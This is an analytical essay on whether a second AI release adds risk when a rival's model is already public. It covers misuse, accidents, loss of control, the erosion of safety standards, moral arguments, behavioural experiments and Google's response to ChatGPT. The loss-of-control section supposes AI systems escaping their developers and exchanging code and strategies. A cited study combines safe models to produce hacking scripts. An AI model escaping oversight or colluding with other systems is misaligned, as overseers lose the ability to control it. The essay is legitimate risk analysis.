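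An invented example illustrates how much these conditions matter. Suppose 1,000 people would use AI to break into a company's network this year if they could. The first mover's model has no safeguards. Of these people, 600 know about the model, 480 of those get it to work, and 5% of the 480 succeed, which makes 24 successful attacks. A follower with a better-known and more convenient model then drops its safeguards too. Its model reaches 300 of the 520 people who weren't using the first one, and 5% of them succeed, adding 15 successful attacks. Half of the original 480 now use both models, which raises their success rate from 5% to 7% and adds about 5 more.

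The total rises from 24 attacks to about 44, even though the second model is no more capable than the first. If the follower had kept safeguards that stop nine in ten of these attacks, it would have added about 2 attacks instead of 20. The second release would have added no attacks only if everyone it reached was already using the first model and gained nothing from a second.

Combining models can even reverse the argument. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) used a strong model with good safeguards for the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task, and a weaker model without them for the easy but malicious parts. The combination produced hacking scripts and other harmful material at much higher rates than either model alone. So once a weak model without safeguards is public, a later and stronger model can be more dangerous than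 it would have been alone, even if the stronger model never produces anything malicious.

Premise 1 is also weaker if the first mover's model is closed. Suppose its safeguards stop a particular attacker 80% of the time. If a second closed model has equally good safeguards that fail independently, an attacker who tries both has a 36% chance of getting past at least one, up from 20%. Attackers can also switch to the second model if the first mover bans them, tightens its safeguards or withdraws its model.

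### Accidents

A model can also accidentally harm its own users. Williams and colleagues give the examples of bad medical advice, help with a suicide attempt, and "AI psychosis", in which conversations with a chatbot damage someone's mental health. People who use the follower's model are no safer because an equally careless rival exists, and total harm grows with the number of people exposed.

Suppose the first mover has 10 million users and its model seriously harms one in 100,000 of them each year, or 100 people. A follower then attracts 14 million users, 4 million of them from the first mover. If its model is just as risky, the yearly total doubles to 200, with 60 people harmed by the first model and 140 by the second. If the follower's stronger safeguards cut the rate to one in 500,000, its model harms only 28 people and the total falls to 88, below the 100 harmed each year before its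 release.

A second release can therefore reduce accidents if the follower is more careful and wins over enough of the first mover's users. This is a good reason to release a safer product, but it does not justify relaxing safeguards on the grounds that a rival's are weak.

A second model may also help by adding variety. When many services depend on one model, a single flaw can affect them all. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to the Meltdown and Spectre attacks, which threatened computers everywhere because so many used the same processor designs. They suggest that open models could make failures less uniform, because people adapt the models in different ways. Tse and colleagues warn, however, that many applications share the same few open models and inherit their flaws. A correction to an open model also reaches only those who choose to install it, whereas the developer of a closed model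 can correct a flaw for every customer.

### Loss of control

The argument that a second release adds little risk is least plausible for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can't stop it. If each model has an independent 1% chance of causing such an event, the chance that at least one of N models does so is 1 − 0.99^N. This is 1.99% for two models and 4.9% for five, so the second release adds almost as much risk as the first. Williams and colleagues warn that the risk could be higher, because systems that escaped might exchange code and strategies.

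But models are unlikely to fail independently, since developers train them with similar methods on similar data. The table compares three assumptions, all of which give each model a 1% chance of failure. In the middle column, about half of that chance comes from a flaw that all the models share, and the rest comes from flaws specific to each one.

| Number of models | Chance of at least one failure if independent | If about half the risk is shared | If all the risk is shared |
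|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 1.5% | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 3.0% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.4% | 1% |

If each model has a 1% chance of failure and all the risk is shared, further releases leave the chance of at least one failure at 1%, but any failure affects every model. The "already out there" argument therefore seems to hold for the chance of a failure, but not for the number of models that fail. Five such models produce 0.05 failures on average, however much of the risk is shared. Correlation only affects whether the failures tend to happen separately or together.

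The effect of correlation between failures depends on how the harm from them combines. If one failure would be as bad as five, perhaps because one would kill everyone, correlation reduces the risk added by a second release. If the harm from each failure adds up, correlation doesn't change the expected harm. If defenders could contain one runaway system but not five at once, correlation makes a second release more dangerous.

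Some evidence suggests that models make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Both papers studied ordinary wrong answers, and nobody knows whether models that share such errors would also escape control under the same circumstances.

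A reader of *marginal risk is bs* constructed a case in which a late entrant adds little risk. Each of three developers has an 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone, and a 10% chance of making that system safe. The first system built decides the outcome for everyone. The chance of catastrophe is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two, and 89.3% with three, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points. The post's author conceded the point and replied that simpler estimates, in which each developer adds its own share of the risk, work better when the risk is small. The risk added by one more developer therefore looks most negligible when the total risk is so high that everyone ought to stop.

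### What a company must know about its rival

Some safety frameworks allow a company to lower its safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. Companies may see little point in paying for safeguards that don't make the world noticeably safer. Williams and colleagues argue that a company must establish three things about its rival's model and its own before it acts on this reasoning. They found that the frameworks don't explain how to establish any of them.

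A company that wants to weaken its safeguards because a rival has already released a dangerous model must establish that the rival's model has the dangerous capability. This is hard to determine even for a company's own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. An outsider usually has to rely on what the rival has published, which may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on tests that aren't comparable. If the company overestimates the rival's model, it will weaken its own safeguards in response to a danger that doesn't exist.

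The company must also establish that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards. Rivals keep some of their measures secret, for security or commercial reasons, and outsiders can't discover all of them by talking to the model. Two companies may also use different techniques that work equally well. Companies seem to have no rigorous way to measure how well their own safeguards work, let alone a rival's. A company that misjudges this may release a model with weaker safeguards than its rival's while believing the rival's are just as weak.

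The second developer must then establish that weaker safeguards on its own model would not meaningfully increase the total risk. It has to decide what counts as a meaningful increase, which safeguards it could relax, and by how much. It also has to check the conditions for misuse and consider accidents and loss of control separately, since it could be right about one kind of harm and wrong about the others.

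All three judgements have to be right. If a company has an 80% chance of getting each one right, and its errors are independent, it will get all three right only 51% of the time. The errors are also probably biased in one direction. People tend to overrate their own precautions and underrate their rivals', and a company that is losing customers has an incentive to believe that its safeguards are unnecessary.

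Better information would help, and companies have sometimes tested one another's models. Strict safeguards may also hurt a company less than it fears. The GovAI brief notes that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and protect a company if something goes wrong.

### Sudden and gradual erosion

According to Williams and colleagues, standards could still erode in two ways even if companies judged their rivals perfectly. One is a sudden erosion, which can happen if every company measures itself against its riskiest competitor. The least responsible company then sets the standard for the whole industry, and a single defection can cause the rest to relax their safeguards at about the same time.

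Suppose five companies each block 95% of dangerous requests. One cuts its rate to 60%, and the other four respond by cutting theirs to 65%. Each of the four can truthfully say it is still more careful than the worst company, but the share of dangerous requests it lets through has risen sevenfold, from 5% to 35%.

Risk can also build up gradually. A company may decide that a small increase in risk is acceptable, and its model then becomes part of the baseline for the next company. If each release adds 5% to the current level of risk, ten releases raise it by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), although no company approved an increase of more than 5%. If the companies had instead kept the total within 5% of the original level, the first release would have reached that limit.

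The increases compound quickly if releases are frequent. Ten companies each releasing four models would take 40 such steps in a year, multiplying the risk by about seven. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth and singles out open models, arguing that developers should not justify an open release by comparing it with the previous one.

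A developer can also meet any limit on the risk added per release by making smaller releases. If the limit is 2%, a company that wants to add 5% can release three intermediate versions in quick succession. *marginal risk is bs* makes this objection and says a limit on the rate of increase would be more sensible, though its author had not seen anyone propose one. Such a limit would have to cover the whole industry, because if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% a month, the total rises by about 10% a month.

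This assumes that nothing reduces the risk between releases, but companies patch their software, governments improve their defences, and old models fall out of use. If defenders cut the risk by 5% between releases, the total stays roughly level. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that releasing open models gives defenders new tools, but lowers the overall risk only if defences improve faster than attackers' abilities. They recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend, because a company that looks only at the small risk added by its own release won't find out which is improving faster.

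### Which baseline to use

The idea of marginal risk entered the AI debate largely through a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues. They wanted to stop people from blaming open models for dangers that already existed, such as biological information that anyone could read on Wikipedia. In their six-step method, an analyst names a specific threat, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the remaining assumptions. They applied this method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete.

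In February 2024, Kapoor and his colleagues judged that open image generators added considerable risk compared with earlier tools such as Photoshop, because people with no skill could now make sexual pictures of a specific person. They judged the added risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers and defenders already had other tools. But they made that assessment long before AI had the hacking abilities that led OpenAI to slow the release of Astra, so it can't justify a release now.

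These comparisons are mostly between open models as a class and older technology or closed models. A company that compares its model with a competitor's asks a much narrower question, because its baseline already includes the danger from the competitor's model. Kapoor and his colleagues also say their method can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and leaves out unforeseen dangers.

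The Frontier Model Forum describes, from the developers' side, the dilemma of choosing between a fixed and a moving baseline. A fixed baseline keeps standards steady, but it can hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on. It also doesn't reflect changes in the world unrelated to AI. A moving baseline reflects those changes but lets an irresponsible developer shift the standard for everyone.

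A company could use both a fixed baseline, to decide whether the total risk is acceptable, and a moving one, to estimate how much its own restraint would achieve. If the total is too high and its own restraint would achieve little, the sensible conclusion is that several companies need to act together. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

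*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. For AI, a limit stated as a percentage increase would let each company add more risk as the existing risk grows. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%, a company allowed to raise it by 5% can add 0.05 percentage points. If the chance has already reached 20%, the same limit lets a company add a full percentage point.

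Other industries also compare new products with existing ones, but usually with good ones. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". It requires a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art, so the requirement becomes stricter as railways become safer. By contrast, a company that compares its model with the riskiest one on the market faces a requirement that loosens whenever a competitor releases a riskier one. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline regulator accepting weaker safety measures from one company because another had killed more passengers.

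Some developers also count models that don't exist yet, arguing that a rival will soon release one. This argument depends on what *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) calls counterfactual possession, meaning how far attackers and defenders would have obtained the same knowledge without the publication. A government with its own skilled researchers might soon build a disinformation tool whatever anyone else published, but a small criminal group might not.

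Forecasts about rivals can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two companies would each prefer that neither released, but each thinks the other will release within months. Both therefore release, and each can then cite the other's release as proof that its forecast was right. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that companies that take their competitors' expected models into account may all act recklessly because each expects the others to.

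### Whether "someone else would do it" is an excuse

A second release might be wrong even if it made no difference. In his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because someone else would do the work anyway. He also imagined 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each leaves one villager hungry. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no bandit makes a difference that any villager could notice, but all the villagers still go hungry.

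Glover concluded that when harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a share of it, even if the share is too small to notice. His conclusion applies well to the gradual erosion of safety standards. If ten companies each raise the risk by 5%, together they raise it by 63%, and none of them can escape blame by saying that its own 5% is negligible. The conclusion applies less well to harms that either happen or don't, because the last contribution may add nothing.

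Derek Parfit discussed those cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes the outcome worse, since the man would have died anyway. If that excused them, neither would have done anything wrong. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the act by itself makes no difference.

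Some courts reason in a similar way. The GovAI brief gives the example of a miner who works at five asbestos mines, none of which protects him. Exposure at any two is enough to give him mesothelioma, a cancer, so each company can correctly say that he would have fallen ill without its contribution. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable. Williams and colleagues think AI developers could be treated the same way when several models contribute to one person's injury, for example through sexual images made without consent.

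A follower has a better defence than the shooters or the mining companies, because it acts after the first mover and in response to it. Parfit made an exception for something like this in another of his cases, where one person tricks a man into drinking poison that will soon kill him painfully. A second person then does the only thing that can save someone else's life, which also kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thought that the second person acted rightly and that only the poisoner harmed the man, because the second person would not have acted this way without the poison.

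A follower that releases a useful model only because a rival has already made the danger unavoidable could appeal to this case. But it would have to show that the danger was unavoidable and that its own release did not add to it, which is seldom true of accidents or loss of control. It would also have to show that it would have held back if its rival had. Companies that would all have released within a few months, whoever went first, are more like the two shooters.

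*Marginal risk is bs* makes a simpler objection. If a laboratory is so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, learning that another laboratory is just as careless doesn't make its own conduct acceptable. The paper grants that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but questions whether it covers putting everyone's lives at risk. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists use a milder form of this reasoning. If several laboratories already work with a virus, the added risk from one more may seem fairly low. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, so the reasoning starts from a level of risk that regulators partly control.

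The post also objects that such reasoning treats other developers' behaviour as fixed, when they could agree to hold back together. A developer that cites a rival's release to justify its own makes such an agreement harder to reach, because the next developer can then cite both releases.

A developer that lowers its safeguards to match a rival's may also weaken its legal position. Companies sometimes argue in court that they could not have foreseen a harm. According to the GovAI brief, that defence is hard to sustain for a company that identified the risk, introduced safeguards against it and later removed them because a competitor had none.

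## Experiments on people who act after others

Since the 1990s, economists have studied how people decide after watching others. Their participants were mostly students and online volunteers, who guessed about urns, opened boxes and competed in simulated races for small sums.

### Guessing the urn

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) reports the best-known early test of information cascades. One urn held two light balls and one dark ball, and another held two dark balls and one light. The experimenters secretly picked an urn at random. Six students then took turns to draw a ball privately, put it back and announce which urn they thought it was, earning money for a correct guess. Each student heard the earlier guesses but did not see the earlier draws. Each student's draw was therefore a private signal that was right two times out of three.

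If the first two students both guess the light urn, a third who draws a dark ball should ignore the ball, like the third developer in the cascade model. In 56 rounds with these urns, earlier guesses favored one urn strongly enough to start a cascade, and a cascade formed in 41 of them, or 73%. In some cascades, the students settled on the wrong urn. In theory this should happen in about one in five cascades, because the first two balls are both misleading one time in nine and both right four times in nine.

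A run of identical guesses doesn't prove that anyone reasoned like this, because a student who always goes by her own ball will also join the run whenever her ball matches it. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, set up an experiment to tell the two explanations apart. They found little sign of rational updating, and the rule of following one's own signal explained their data much better.

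### How readily people override their own signal

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments of this kind and worked out which choice would have paid better in each situation. When participants would have earned more by following others against their own signal, most stuck with their signal. On average, they gave it up only when the odds against it were worse than 2 to 1, although they should have done so whenever the odds were worse than even.

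Part of this result came from the method. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, pointed out that Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the signals from the data, whereas the participants knew the true figure. In a small sample, signals can by chance be much more or less accurate than their true reliability. For four of the experimental set-ups, the estimates implied that the first person to choose, who had nobody to follow, should go against her own signal. Ziegelmeyer and his colleagues redid the analysis with the true figures, on a dataset about 95% the same as Weizsäcker's. The size of Weizsäcker's dataset in the table comes from the Overcoming Bias blog post about the paper, *The Wisdom Of Others*, and the 53% comes from a working-paper version.

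| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 29,923 | 30,683 |
| Participants | 2,813 | 2,948 |
| How often people followed others when that paid better | 44% | 60% |
| Share of possible earnings they made in those situations | 53% | 87% |
| Chance of being wrong at which the average person drops her own signal | 68% | 61% |

The corrected figures still show a bias, since people relied on their own signal 92% of the time when that was the better choice. But the bias is modest and may depend on how much practice people get. It nearly disappeared in a later experiment that Ziegelmeyer and colleagues ran, with almost 20,000 choices in a single set-up.

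A modest bias towards one's own signal makes cascades more reliable but doesn't prevent them. In the cascade model, with tests that were right 70% of the time, developer B tossed a coin when its own bad results conflicted with A's release. An average participant in B's place would hold back, because she needs better than even odds to go against her own signal. If B releases, C can therefore conclude that A and B both had good results. Even if C's own results are bad, the chance that the step is safe is still 70%, which is above both thresholds in the table, so C copies the other two and the cascade starts with the third developer, as before. However, the chance that a dangerous step ends in a run of releases falls from about 25% to about 16%.

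Weaker tests delay the cascade. If the tests were right only 60% of the time, C would put the probability of safety at 60% after bad results, and the average participant would go by her own tests. The next developer would ignore its own results only after a third release.

Reluctance to follow may not carry over to AI. Participants in these experiments know how reliable everyone's signal is and that the others are also trying to guess right, but a developer knows neither about a rival. Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong found that people read too much into actions that reveal little. This suggests that followers could give a rival's release too much weight, even if people in urn experiments give earlier guesses too little.

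### Acting too readily and avoiding blame

In the urn experiments, a wrong guess harms only the person who makes it. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, studied decisions in which one person can impose a risky event on everybody. In their real-life example, one team of researchers synthesised the horsepox virus and published its genome. Others might have refrained because of the danger, but their restraint would not have prevented this.

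Eight experiments involved 1,518 people, and three supplementary ones involved another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, while laypeople played games for money. Everyone who could impose an event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it. The unilateralist's curse arises in this situation.

Lewis and his colleagues found two opposing tendencies. People often impose an event when their own information suggests it is only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. They also dislike being solely responsible if the event turns out unexpectedly badly, so they sometimes decline to impose one that looks desirable. The first tendency is usually stronger, so people impose events too often. Fear of sole responsibility reduces this when only a few people can act and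 they know that the stakes are high.

Baldava's simulation in *Unilateralist* reproduces the game from the fifth experiment. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. If at least one member of the group chooses B, everyone gets B. Otherwise, the group opens A. Each member receives a private hint about where the prize is and the probability, from 51% to 100%, that the hint is correct. Members decide privately how strong a hint for B must be before they act on it. The table gives the thresholds from Baldava's formulas, which approximate the data of Lewis and colleagues.

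| Group size | Best threshold | Average threshold for a 1-cent prize | Average threshold for a $1 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 76% | 80% |
| 10 | 90% | 76% | 80% |
| 40 | 96% | 77% | 81% |

The best threshold rises steeply with the size of the group, as the unilateralist's curse implies, but people's actual thresholds hardly change. Suppose the prize is in A and the group has ten members. If all of them act on hints of 76% or more, there is a 46% chance that somebody wrongly opens B. With the best threshold, the chance is about 10%.

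In a group of three playing for a dollar, by contrast, the average participant was too cautious. That fits the finding that fear of responsibility matters most when few people can act and more is at stake. By one count, there are three to ten frontier AI developers. In a group of that size, the two tendencies might nearly balance, or readiness to act might be much stronger.

### Whether a first mover takes away the fear of blame

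A follower can't be solely responsible for a risk that another developer has already created. If a developer holds back because it fears sole responsibility, another developer's first move could remove that restraint. Followers would then be more willing to release a model than first movers with the same test results, even if they had learned nothing new about safety.

This is plausible, but none of the experiments described here tested it. Lewis and colleagues' summary of their experiments mentions no condition in which participants saw someone else act first, and in the box game everyone chooses privately. The game would need new rules to test the idea, because once one member has opened B, a second member's choice changes nothing. A second AI release, however, can add to the harm, and its developer can be blamed for that.

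The economist Reuben reports an experiment in which people sent antisocial messages, some dishonest and others honest but unfavourable. People who acted with a partner found such behaviour more acceptable and felt less guilty, but only if the partner took an active part in the decision. A first mover takes no part in its follower's decision, so its example may not reduce the follower's guilt. However, the follower can cite that example afterwards, and a company may care more about what it can say in public than about how guilty its directors feel.

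A suitable experiment would have to separate the effect of shared blame from the effect of information, since seeing someone act normally reveals something about their private signal. Experimenters could show every participant the first person's signal and vary only whether that person had acted. The act would then reveal nothing new, so if participants were more willing to act after someone else had, shared blame would be a likely reason. The experiment would also need each further act to make a bad outcome worse, as a second AI release can.

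In *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, by Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, participants chose in sequence whether to invest, without knowing their place in the order. They saw how many people before them had invested but not how many had declined, which is close to what AI developers see of one another.

### A race between two companies

The experiment closest to AI development has no private signals. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific and analysed the choices of 338 of them. They paired participants at random and told each to act as a company in a technological race.

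In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice. Safe development moved a player forward by one step and unsafe development by one and a half. Each player earned 1 point if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

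Only the winner, or both players if they tied, risked a setback, which wiped out everything a player had earned in the race. A player who had chosen unsafe every time faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the pair's group. A player who had chosen unsafe half the time faced half the maximum risk.

The next table compares what participants did from the second round onwards with what a pair would earn by always choosing unsafe in a nine-round race, the average length under these rules. Two players who always chose safe would each earn 59 points at every level of risk.

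| Maximum risk | Share of choices that were unsafe | Expected points each if both always choose unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose unsafe would lose nearly everything, yet participants still chose unsafe more than half the time. Contrary to what Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment, people played no more safely at 90% than at 60%, and their general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict unsafe play.

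The difference between the 10% group and the other two is small to moderate and should be interpreted with caution. The researchers added that group later, after the first results surprised them. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. Once the analysis controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the level of risk had no statistically significant effect.

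### What the opponent did last

After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. In their main analysis, the best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's previous choice. The odds that a player would choose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. A player who would otherwise choose unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time.

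The size of this effect is uncertain. It is weaker in the analysis the researchers planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more prone to unsafe play than others. In that analysis, if a player chose safe in the previous round, an unsafe choice by the opponent multiplies the player's odds of choosing unsafe by about 1.3, compared with 1.9 in a similar version of the main analysis. The result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent reaction may therefore reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start. But allowing for differences between pairs could also hide part of a real reaction, because two players who provoke each other will both make many unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their figures don't isolate cause and effect.

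The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose unsafe more often if both players had just chosen safe, but this was significant only when the analysis included the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe opponent, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose unsafe again.

The reaction to an opponent, whatever its exact size, can't come from learning about safety, because the instructions told players exactly how the risk worked and the opponent had no private information about it. An unsafe choice by the opponent was equally likely under any hypothesis a player might have about the danger, so its likelihood ratio was 1 and it gave no evidence about the danger. A player could still learn that this opponent was aggressive, or copy a strategy that seemed to work.

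The "already out there" argument doesn't apply either, because each player's risk depended only on their own choices. An unsafe opponent didn't reduce or replace the harm a player could suffer. Only L, the loss from leaving the market to a rival, could change in the earlier formula for when a developer releases.

That loss could be large. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90%, and the opponent chooses unsafe once. A player who stays safe throughout loses by half a step and earns 8.6 points. A player who responds with one unsafe choice in another round ties the race and takes a 10% risk of losing everything, for an expected 54 points. Matching the opponent is sensible here even at the highest level of risk, although the pair would have done better if neither had chosen unsafe.

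Players were also more likely to switch to safe development if their opponent had just chosen it. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model to interpret the results, in which players always choose safe development, always choose unsafe development, or start with either one and then copy their opponent's last choice. Starting safe and then copying is the only stable strategy when the maximum risk is 90%, while always choosing unsafe development is stable when it is 10%. Copying therefore spreads whichever choice comes first, and a developer's restraint can influence its rivals as much as its recklessness does if they can see it.

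### From volunteers to company boards

The policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges in the experiments by Lewis and colleagues resemble company directors more than the other participants do, but their choices were the least realistic because the scenarios were hypothetical. The people who risked real money were laypeople playing for a dollar or less. In the race experiment, bonuses came to at most £5. *Information Cascades* describes cascade experiments with financial market professionals, but these participants still knew how reliable their signals were.

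Higher stakes could make a board more careful or less careful. Participants in the box game asked for stronger hints when the prize rose from one cent to a dollar, which suggests that people take more care when more depends on the outcome. But an AI company's possible gains grow along with the possible harm. Its directors also answer to investors, who can see what rivals earn but may not see what the company's own tests found.

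Reputation matters more to directors than to anonymous volunteers, and its effect is also unclear. Overcoming Bias suggests that people may stick to their own judgement because copying others makes them look unsure. A reader replied that concern for reputation can also lead people to conform, and said that a study they had co-authored, using data from outside the laboratory, suggested this. If a release causes an accident, the board looks reckless if it acted alone, but can say it followed industry practice if three rivals had released first.

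Boards also have time, lawyers and technical staff, while players in the race had two minutes for each choice. Advice could correct simple mistakes, such as counting each release in a run as independent evidence of safety. It is less likely to stop boards from reacting to competition, because matching an unsafe rival in the race often made sense for the individual player.

The race experiment differs from AI development most in who bears the harm. Players who won through unsafe development risked only their own earnings, and they still took large risks. If a released model helps criminals attack a hospital, patients and staff bear much of the harm, so the company that released it has less reason of its own to be careful than the players had.

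## How rivals followed ChatGPT and OpenAI's o1

OpenAI moved first twice in two years, and rivals followed within months each time. On 30 November 2022 it released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use for free. On 12 September 2024 it released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. ChatGPT was a new product based on methods that other companies already used. The release of o1 was closer to a scaling step, because it revealed a new way to use computing power to get better answers. Information about Google's response to ChatGPT comes from leaks and its executives' accounts. The fullest account of how a rival followed o1 comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which published a paper about its reasoning model, R1.

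### The chatbots Google kept private

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020. Three people with knowledge of the decision told the New York Times that Google considered it too risky to release (the article appears in Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*). In 2021 Google announced LaMDA, a model for conversation, and warned that people could misuse it and that it might repeat biased or misleading claims. Only a few outsiders got to try it.

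Four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, explained this caution to the Associated Press. He said that Google did not yet want people to mass-produce text without any controls, and that it would not be responsible for Google to be "the people driving that" (O'Brien, 2023, *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*). He was objecting to leading such a release, not necessarily to joining one later. The remark fits the dislike of sole responsibility that Lewis and colleagues found in their experiments, though one sentence in an interview can't prove this was the motive.

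At a company meeting in December 2022, Google employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Newsio (2022) reported that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that Google had similar capabilities but that mistakes would harm it more because people have to trust its answers. According to Entrepreneur, Dean mentioned "reputational risk" and said that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup".

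Google was therefore worried about harming both the public and its own reputation. A rival's release can reduce the second worry without reducing the first. In TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, a commentator predicted that ChatGPT would take criticism that Google would otherwise have received, and that its errors would teach people to be sceptical of chatbots. Pichai made a similar point in October 2025, recalling that the launch had excited him because he knew "the window had shifted", as quoted in NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*.

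### A lower bar for release

Less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, a panel of senior Google executives met to review the company's AI plans, according to a New York Times article reprinted by Deccan Herald. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the panel that chief executive Sundar Pichai was pushing hard for releases. In a recording reviewed by the Times, Jen Gennai, who ran the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles, told her staff that Walker had called AI the company's priority, asked for concerns and told the executives to get in line. Some of them said they would maintain safety standards.

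In January 2023 the Times reported on an internal Google presentation that set out plans for more than 20 new products and a version of the company's search engine with a chatbot. Google also decided to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI tools. Fast Company Middle East contrasted this decision with the slower course of redesigning search. For the search chatbot, Google's priorities were accuracy, safety and removing misinformation. For other products its standard was lower, and it planned to curb hateful, dangerous or false output without trying to prevent all of it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and called the change disappointing.

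Gennai described the new standard to her group in December, according to *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by Insurance Journal. Google scores products on how ready they are for release. Gennai said that child safety still required a score of 100%, but that fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, might not need 99%, and 80% or 85% might be enough for a launch. Employees also said that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive flaws in products that the company called experiments.

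Pichai disputed parts of this picture in Hard Fork's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023). He said he had not personally issued the "code red" that newspapers had reported, although others at Google might have used the phrase. When the hosts asked about the "green lane", a new fast track for approvals, he said it was meant to remove bottlenecks and that Google's commitment to safety was unwavering.

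Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 (Fortune, 2023). That same week, Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology (Sraders, 2023). Google opened Bard to some members of the public on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's launch.

Google's own tests gave it reasons to delay Bard. Employees who tried the chatbot before the launch reported that its advice on landing a plane would cause a crash and that its advice on scuba diving could kill. In March, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that she removed this recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai said she had corrected wrong assumptions and added further risks, and that a group of senior leaders then approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards. Some employees thought Google had tested Bard enough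 and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

### What ChatGPT taught Google

Google learned much more from ChatGPT about demand than about feasibility, because it already had a working chatbot. Google CEO Sundar Pichai credited OpenAI with finding a "product market fit" and said the warm reception had surprised him, perhaps because Google had looked more at where such models go wrong. By April 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

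ChatGPT also seemed to threaten Google's search business, which was worth $149 billion a year. Dexter Thillien, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, doubted that the threat was serious, telling O'Brien that ChatGPT's answers were too inaccurate and outdated and its running costs too high. But Google had a great deal to lose if he was wrong. In the earlier formula, ChatGPT raised both the gain from releasing (G) and the loss from staying out (L).

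The launch was weak evidence of safety. Dean's comparison with a small startup implies he thought Google should have a higher bar for release than OpenAI. With the earlier figures, a follower whose own tests suggest danger puts the probability of safety at 30%. If the first mover releases half the time when its own results are bad, its release raises that probability to only 36%.

Google could learn more from how people responded to ChatGPT, because a chatbot's mistakes are frequent and easy to notice. ChatGPT gave many false answers, and people kept using it. This showed Google, which was worried about its reputation, that the public would tolerate such mistakes, but the false answers were still just as harmful to anyone who relied on them.

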